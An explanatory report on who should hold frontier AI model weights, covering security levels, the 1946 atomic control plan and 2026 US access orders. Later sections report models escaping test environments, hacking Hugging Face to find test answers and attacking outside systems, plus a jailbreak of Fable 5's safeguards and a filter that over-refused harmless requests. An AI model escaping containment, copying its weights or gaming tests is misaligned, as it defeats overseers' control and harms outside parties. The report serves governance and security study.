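# Who should hold a highly capable AI system: national and international custody arrangements

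## What holding an AI system means and what can go wrong

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. As models have grown more capable, governments, companies and scholars have begun to argue over who should hold the strongest ones, where, and under whose orders. Some would leave each model with the company that built it. Others want a single government project, one facility for the whole world, or a treaty that bans the most dangerous systems.

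Custody of an AI system means physical and legal possession of its weights and the machines that run it. The custodian is the company, government or international body that possesses them. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability reached so far.

### What there is to hold

A custodian looks after the weights, the compute, the staff who know the methods, and the right to let others use the system.

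The weights come first because they hold the results of all the expensive work. The American research organisation RAND (2024) built its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on this point. A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The report cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while getting a thousand tokens (about 750 words) out of a finished model cost less than half a cent. These figures are old now, but the large gap between training and running costs still matters.

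Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run models. Nobody can use a model's weights without it. Some proposals concentrate on this hardware because inspectors can count chips, and nobody can copy a data centre the way they can copy a file of weights.

The methods are harder to keep in custody because people carry some of them in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights provide one working model immediately, whereas a stolen method is useless until someone with chips, data and engineers applies it, but can then improve every model they build. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough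 to leak through an overheard phone call. At the highest level of protection the paper describes, researchers would face travel restrictions, do no remote work on the protected methods and perhaps live on site. Custody of a frontier system would then involve a degree of custody over its staff, which would be awkward to write into a treaty.

The remaining part of holding a system is the right to grant access to it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes a patchwork in which AI companies set terms case by case while governments try to regain some control. Unauthorised people can gain access to a model even when its weights remain secure. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a contractor's access reportedly let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. A customer can also copy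 much of a model's capability without obtaining the weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In a joint advisory, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models by drawing billions of tokens from them over millions of requests.

### Why weights are harder to guard than uranium

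States have decades of experience in guarding uranium, which is heavy and radioactive and needs a large plant to make it fit for a bomb. Because uranium can be in only one place, removing ten kilograms from a store leaves a shortage that a careful inspector can find. Copying an AI system's weights leaves the original in place, so a similar check would not reveal the theft.

The arithmetic of copying is short. Take a model with one trillion parameters (a parameter is one of the numbers in the file) and store each parameter in two bytes:

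- 1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.
- A one-gigabit link carries one billion bits a second.
- 16 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 16,000 seconds, or a little under four and a half hours.

Rounding each parameter to half a byte, at some cost in quality, brings the transfer down to about 67 minutes.

Once a model's weights have been copied, nobody can recall the copy. By 2024, RAND could cite at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. Unlike stolen uranium, stolen weights can be handed back while the state keeps a copy, so their return doesn't prove that the state no longer has them.

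Two terabytes is still much more than a model normally needs to send out, and defenders can exploit the difference. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for developers who expect the strongest states to spy on them, would put a hardware limit on the speed of the outgoing line from the rooms that contain the weights. If the limit were one megabit a second, sending out the two terabytes would take about six months, but the line could still carry some 20,000 words of text every second.

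This defence is weak against distillation. A billion tokens of answers come to four or five gigabytes, which the same slow line could carry in about ten hours. A limit tight enough to prevent theft of the weights may therefore do little to stop someone from copying the model's abilities, so Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the things to protect. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work.

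### Four failures

Custody can fail in ways other than theft. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks what an American government project to build AGI would need to be safe. She uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The dangers she discusses are theft, escape, misuse by the people in charge, and military action or sabotage by a hostile state.

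Escape means that the system gets out of containment and acts on computers outside the environment its keepers gave it. In the worst case, it copies its own weights to machines its keepers do not control. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a powerful enough model might do this before its training was complete. Developers saw containment fail in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues class a model that tries to copy its own weights elsewhere as a kind of insider threat. They think most of the defences against spies also work against such a model, although their first draft has no measures specific to a model with aims of its own.

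Security against outsiders does not prevent misuse by the custodian, who already has access to the system. A company could use its system against competitors, and a government could use one against domestic opponents or other states. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build it, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. If he is right, any custodian needs someone to oversee it.

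Finally, a rival state that fears the holder will gain a permanent lead may sabotage or bomb the data centre while it still can (a preventive attack).

Measures that prevent one of these failures can make another worse, and secrecy is the clearest example. A security officer would want a sealed building with no outside connections and a short list of vetted staff, but to other countries such a site looks like a weapons programme. In a 2026 position paper on open-weight models, the American developer Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. A Chinese planner could make the same argument about the United States. Letting inspectors in might reassure that planner, but each inspector with access to the weights is another possible source of leaks. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless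 the number of people with authorised access is cut to roughly the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If the stricter view is correct, an international inspectorate of any size would have to work without access to the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the discussion of theft uses a scale RAND published in 2024. It sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a security level (SL) for each class.

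| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | 1 | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

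Insiders are classed as SL3 because they start with access, even though they have far less money than a syndicate. The most capable states can run more than a hundred SL4-class operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-class ones.

RAND also listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories. They include software flaws, stolen passwords, tampered equipment, bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. Strong defence against one kind does not make up for weak defence against another, because an attacker can reach the weights through either. The benchmarks therefore call for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

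The scale is more trustworthy at its lower levels than at the top. It rests largely on interviews with 32 experts, who mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. One view was that SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, and another was that no system would ever much hinder attackers of the highest class. RAND also defines the top level more cautiously, describing an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by such attackers. In 2024 RAND judged this level "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

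### How close anyone is to the highest level

The leading developers appear to be far from this level of security. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. This is second-hand and the sources are anonymous, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives frontier companies in general much the same rating. According to the table, these companies can expect to hold off a million-dollar operation, but the operation they have most reason to fear could cost a billion dollars.

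The most detailed plan for closing the gap is a draft by Thiergart and colleagues, who work with the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit group includes security staff from the big developers, and it wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft starts with what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Under the plan, companies would cut their whole development network off from outside networks and keep the weights in still more isolated enclaves, each inside a single facility.

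Several parts of this plan may not work. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers, whether anyone can reliably detect data that an enemy has poisoned, or whether long-distance links can be secured against a state. If the links cannot be secured, training one model across several sites may become impractical. That would push custodians towards fewer, larger sites, which are easier to protect from theft but also easier for a hostile state to attack.

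Other papers propose government help. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published in 2025 by Nevo, who also co-wrote the RAND report, proposes a national programme to reach that level. *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals published by IAPS in 2026, would have the National Security Agency offer developers and data centres voluntary help in detecting threats. It also proposes a small pilot to test secure ways of running models.

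At least one developer has scaled back its own security commitments. In the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the strongest safeguards it had once planned might be impossible without collective action, and quoted RAND on SL5 as an example. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic has an interest in saying that it cannot keep a costly promise, but RAND, which had made no such promise, reached a similar view two years earlier. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic also delayed its next model by six weeks to work on security, and its chief executive said the delay could last longer if progress by January fell short (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

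This suggests that a company on its own cannot keep its weights from a determined major power. A government might fail too. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

### Five questions for every arrangement

Scholars usually sort proposals for AI institutions by what the institution would do. The literature review *International AI Institutions*, for instance, reviews 49 proposals under seven headings, including scientific consensus-building, enforcement of restrictions and joint research. Two bodies under the same heading can still differ completely in where the model weights are and who controls them, and five questions bring out those differences.

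1. Who holds the system? The answer has to say where the machines stand as well as who owns them, because the state on whose soil they stand can usually seize them.
2. Who can order its use or shutdown? Possession and authority can lie with different parties. A kill switch, meaning a way for an authorised party to shut down the machines, is only as good as the rule about who may use it and the guard who has to obey.
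3. What prevents theft and escape? RAND's levels give a rough common measure for theft. Escape has no equivalent scale in such wide use.
4. How can outsiders check? Verification, the means by which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement, is difficult here because nobody can prove that a secret copy does not exist. Inspectors can count chips and visit buildings far more easily than they can search for a file.
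5. What would a rival state fear? A rival acts on what it believes about the system, and it may believe the worst of a custodian who has done nothing wrong.

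## The 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs and put every dangerous atomic plant under an international body, on conditions that the Soviet Union refused. The plan is an early and unusually full answer to the five questions above, and people who want international control of AI often refer to it. MAGIC, a proposal for one exclusive world AI facility, has much the same design.

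At the start of 1946, only the United States had the atomic bomb, which it had used on Hiroshima and Nagasaki the previous August. That January, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses. To prepare for the talks, an American committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department sought advice from five consultants. David Lilienthal, who headed a public power agency, led the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. After seven weeks, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) completed *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

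### From inspection to ownership

The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, a system in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Most of the steps in making reactor fuel are the same as those in making a bomb, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what the operator meant to do with the product. One estimate was that watching a single uranium enrichment plant would take a staff of 300. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and perhaps even students were working.

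Barnard and colleagues also doubted that able people would work as inspectors. Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon know less than the engineers they were watching, and could hardly search for a type of factory they had never heard of. Each state would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

The consultants proposed that one international owner, an Atomic Development Authority, control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. These activities would be illegal for everyone else. Opening a uranium mine would be a violation whatever the ore was for, and the consultants wanted this "danger signal" to come early enough for other states to act. Inspectors would no longer have to prove a motive, and the authority's staff would know what to look for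 because they would build and run the plants themselves.

States and companies could do the safe work under licence. This covered medical and scientific tracers, small research reactors and some power stations. The consultants expected that about half of all atomic power would still have to come from the authority's own reactors.

The licensed half of the plan depended on the hope that fuel could be "denatured", or mixed with something that would spoil it for bombs but not for reactors. The consultants admitted that a skilled state could reverse the process. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, other scientists attacked the idea soon after publication, and it never worked as the consultants had hoped. Without denaturing, much of what they had classed as safe would have counted as dangerous, and the authority would have had far more to own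 or guard.

A United Nations guard could not hold a plant against the army of the country around it, so the 1946 plan proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one state seized the plants and stockpiles on its soil, the others could do the same, and none would be far behind. But if the international authority collapsed, several states would have the means to make bombs, whereas only one had them in 1946.

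### What Baruch added and what Gromyko offered

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. His speech to the commission on 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The treaty would fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. Baruch argued that there would be little time to respond, because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months.

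Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban the bomb. States would destroy their existing bombs within three months and pass laws to punish violators. The Security Council veto would stay. Critics took the proposal to mean that each state would police itself, but Gromyko denied it. *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report of 31 July 1946 in the Papers Past archive, reports him as saying that the Security Council could impose sanctions and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection.

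| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the dangerous plants? | An international authority | The authority, as owner or manager | Each state |
| Who acts against a violator? | Other states, alone or together | The UN, with no veto | National courts, and the Security Council with a veto |
| What discourages seizure? | Similar plants in several countries | The same, plus penalties | The threat of sanctions |
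| How can outsiders check? | The authority's staff work inside the industry | The same, with a right of access | Unclear at first; later, inspectors under the Security Council |
| What would a rival fear? | The United States keeps its bombs for an unstated period | It keeps them while others survey Soviet uranium | A secret Soviet programme after American disarmament |

### Controls first or disarmament first

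The two governments disagreed most stubbornly about the order of events. Under Baruch's plan, the authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the whole control system was working. Gromyko wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, with a control system to follow.

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, criticized the order of steps in the American plan. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he thought the Soviet Union's only bargaining strengths were that the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States gave up anything. If the Americans then walked out, they would keep their bombs and what they had learned. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

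The Soviet order had the opposite fault, because the United States would have scrapped its bombs before anyone could inspect a Soviet laboratory. It had only about seven bombs in January 1946 and could probably have scrapped them in three months. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had not settled the matter either, since it described a transfer by stages but did not set a date for the United States to stop making bombs.

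The Soviet side softened its position slightly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, reports that in October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his government appeared to oppose any kind of verification. The next month Stalin approved an offer of permanent inspection bodies, but within the Security Council, where he had a veto. By January 1952 the Soviet delegation was proposing that the ban and the controls take effect at the same time, according to an American government chronology in an archive kept by ICAAD. There was still no agreement, so the order of the ban and the controls cannot have been the only obstacle. The Soviet Union also gave up less by making this concession then, because it had its own bombs.

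### The vote and what followed

At the end of December 1946 the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten of its twelve members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Their abstentions could not block the report in the commission, but it went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

Wu (1972), a study for Congress also titled *The Baruch Plan*, traces the slow end of the talks. The Security Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. The commission approved a second report that September, this time with the Soviet Union voting against, and in May 1948 it admitted it had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed the reports in the Security Council that summer. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in a non-binding resolution, by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions. The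 talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

In 1957 states settled for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects national plants without owning them. The 1946 consultants had thought such inspection could not be enough.

### Why the plan failed

Baruch made the veto the centre of the public quarrel, but it was probably the least important issue in dispute. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw the weakness of his position. If a great power broke the treaty, the other states could go to war over it whatever the voting rules were, and if they were unwilling to fight, a vote to punish it would have had no effect. Dropping the veto clause would have met one Soviet objection, but Gromyko had rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

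The American monopoly on the bomb explains more of the plan's failure. Many officials in Washington regarded the bomb as a substitute for the troops they were bringing home from Europe and expected to stay ahead for years, so they felt little pressure to trade it away. Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a device for preserving the monopoly, which was useful propaganda but also a fair description of the plan's early stages.

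Mistrust was growing too. In February and March 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring, Soviet forces missed a deadline to leave Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. Better relations would have helped, but they would not have solved what Zaidi and Dafoe consider a fundamental problem, which is that any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed enough to endanger the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that could have satisfied both countries.

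The strongest evidence concerns the Soviet bomb programme, because it predated every disputed clause. Stalin ordered a crash effort in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the Soviet bomb, but added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up the American one. The Soviet programme and the American monopoly were therefore hardly separate causes, since each government had good reason to think the other would keep or build the weapon.

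Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had enough causes of failure to fail even without one of them. The changes they think might have saved it are drastic, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides. They also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Wu puts more blame on American diplomacy for relying too heavily on a technical design and giving too little thought to what the Soviet Union needed. Both accounts concern whether states would accept the plan. Nobody built the authority, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

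### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons for AI in nuclear history. A few, including one by Emery-Xu and colleagues, revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not suit AI. This is reasonable, but an analogy used that way can only provide warnings or suggestions, not proof that an AI authority would succeed.

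The plan's danger signal is the part that applies best to AI. If only one body could lawfully carry out training runs above a certain size, an unlicensed run of that size would be a violation whatever its purpose. Advanced chips would take the place of uranium, because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. The consultants' worry about ignorant inspectors also applies, perhaps more strongly, because AI changes faster than reactor design did.

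The dispute over sequence also applies to AI. A country with a lead would want to inspect its rival's data centres before slowing down, while the rival would want the slowdown first. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude from the Baruch Plan that a rival will not regard an agreement as fair if it locks in the other side's advantage. The balance may be less lopsided than in 1946, when only one side had the weapon. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right about equal strength, that should make a bargain somewhat easier.

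### Where the analogy fails

The plan depended on uranium being scarce. Barnard and colleagues wrote that if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, protection against its misuse would be vastly more difficult. AI chips are scarce, but model weights can be copied, so an authority could account for every advanced chip in the world and still miss a stolen copy of the weights. The works Hatz reviews acknowledge this gap and add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

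Copying also undermines the 1946 plan's safeguards against seizure. The consultants thought a state that diverted fuel from a licensed power reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs. Baruch put the time at 12 months if a state seized one of the authority's plants, though he warned that secret preparation might make it much shorter. A government that seized a data centre with the weights unlocked could use the system the same day. Spreading sites among countries would still preserve a balance between them, but it would also create more places from which someone could steal the weights.

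The line between safe and dangerous work would also be harder to maintain for AI. Barnard and colleagues expected their line for atomic energy to shift with new discoveries. A limit on the size of AI training runs would have to fall continually, given how quickly better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result. The limit would also affect an existing industry. In 1946 the American government owned the plants and atomic power had no customers, whereas private companies build most frontier AI and sell it throughout the economy.

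Everyone at the 1946 talks accepted that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Several authors in Hatz's review point out that states have no comparable agreement about AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe remark that its accident risks can sound theoretical or even fantastic. Under an AI treaty, governments would be giving up sovereignty because of a forecast. This difference makes a treaty harder to reach, but its importance is easy to exaggerate, because the great powers agreed about the danger in 1946 and still went on to build thousands of bombs.

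Perhaps more importantly, once a state can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. Hatz reports Boudreaux's view that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the superpowers had reached that kind of mutual vulnerability. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such levelling-off in the strategic value of AI. If there is none, rival states may never be able to stop competing without losing much. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an opinion essay about superintelligence, concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

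## Custody by the developer and the US access order of June 2026

The companies that build frontier models keep custody of them, and no authority like the one proposed in 1946 exists for AI. Each company decides who may use its models and on what terms, and the US government intervenes case by case. This arrangement developed without a plan as models became good enough at hacking to worry officials. It came under strain in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all users worldwide.

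### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to put on general sale because it was too good at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance.

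Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a model of similar strength. It offered up to $100 million of free use. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety* reports that those admitted included the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO.

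No government had told Anthropic to hold the model back. That counts in favour of leaving custody with developers, but it also meant that one company chose which banks and software makers worldwide could check their defences first. Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be better placed to do such work. RUSI traces this kind of controlled release to 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages, and sees Glasswing as consolidating a business model more than breaking with the past.

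### The voluntary preview

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that set up a voluntary process for giving the government early access to some models. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

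RUSI asks whether 30 days is the least that a security review needs or just the period that proved negotiable. The figure seems to have come out of bargaining. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

### The order of 12 June

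On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong filters against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either version without a licence, whether they were abroad or in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

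Anthropic could not reliably tell a user's nationality, so it cut off all its customers from both models. Its older models stayed available. The same day, the company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger.

The government had acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sells access to Anthropic's models, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same problem to eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other people can repeat the test. If the result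 is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese model.

Officials have defended the decision without saying much about the evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

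On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready that week, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked the company to limit the model to vetted partners. On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

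By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Even with no order in force, it kept coordinating with officials over which further partners could have Mythos 5.

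### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world. Kessler told the committee that these letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

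The letter cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which makes it an odd basis for an order that also excluded Canadians. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the department some reason to worry about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

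A harder question is whether using a model counts as receiving an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is not a release, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. In 2016 the Commerce Department wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release. It had also concluded in three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

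The department's best reply would be that selling a model's answers gives away some of the technology if a rival can use them to rebuild much of the model, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. An engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its code, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished programs. That seems a sound reading of the current rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is small, and the law may be too old to address the problem.

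An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The department withdrew it a week later.

### Rules that few people have read

Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, and pointed to the executive order as the current framework. He said companies now knew that his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow that framework. This makes it hard to call the preview voluntary, since a company that refuses it risks suddenly losing its foreign customers.

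The administration finished the detailed framework for the preview in August but did not release it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions the public could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The Center for American Progress calls the framework "voluntary" in name only in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, large companies have seen the text, while officials largely left out open-source developers. A coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published.

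RUSI made the main argument against this secrecy in June. It accepts that governments may have good reason to look at a model before release, but objects to a classified threshold, criteria hidden from outsiders, and the lack of an appeal for those the rules exclude. It contrasts this with the European Union, where the AI Act gives the EU's AI Office published powers to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and bring in independent experts. Some secrecy about the tests is defensible, since a public list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA would help attackers. That reason does not justify secrecy about the rules on who gets access, how long the government keeps it, or how a company can challenge a decision.

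### Containment failures in July and September

The June dispute was about what customers could get a model to do. In July it emerged that the developers had trouble containing the models during their own tests. OpenAI was measuring some models' hacking ability, with safeguards turned down, when the models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed, and had broken into other organisations' systems.

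Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who recount these events, attribute the escapes largely to the companies' mistakes, such as badly configured environments. Those mistakes don't explain why the models attacked strangers' computers once they were outside, which is more worrying than the escapes themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute said the behaviour of Mythos 5 in such testing was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without anyone prompting for them.

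In September an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, escaped from a training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later described the changes the company made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, as Campbell (2026) reported on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company's strongest models continually probe the containment for weaknesses. OpenAI also reviews each model before its staff may use it, and again before release.

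OpenAI has also built a kill switch. Its paper *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in the company's research infrastructure in which a model produces output. A job's output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If Control Room fails, the models stop, so an attacker cannot keep them running just by disabling it.

In 35 seconds, a one-gigabit line carries 35 billion bits, or about 0.2% of a two-terabyte model, so a model caught early while copying itself would transfer only a small part. But the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring system has noticed the trouble and someone has decided to act. Anthropic discovered its three cases by looking back at old tests. Slow detection is therefore likely to matter far more than a slow switch, and no switch at OpenAI can stop a copy that is already running on somebody else's machines.

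OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long used them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, the company says that documentation of this general kind should be in place before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

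### The companies' positions in November

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

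The June arrangements would also apparently not cover a model kept inside the company, because the executive order ties the government's 30-day preview to a planned release. Under the public text, outsiders are therefore least likely to see the models that most worry the staff. A developer could still ask the government to assess such a model, and the unpublished framework may go further than the order.

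On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next training run by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. The wait gives staff some time to find problems before a flawed model helps build its successor. But two weeks is short compared with the months that some flaws in Anthropic's containment may have gone unnoticed.

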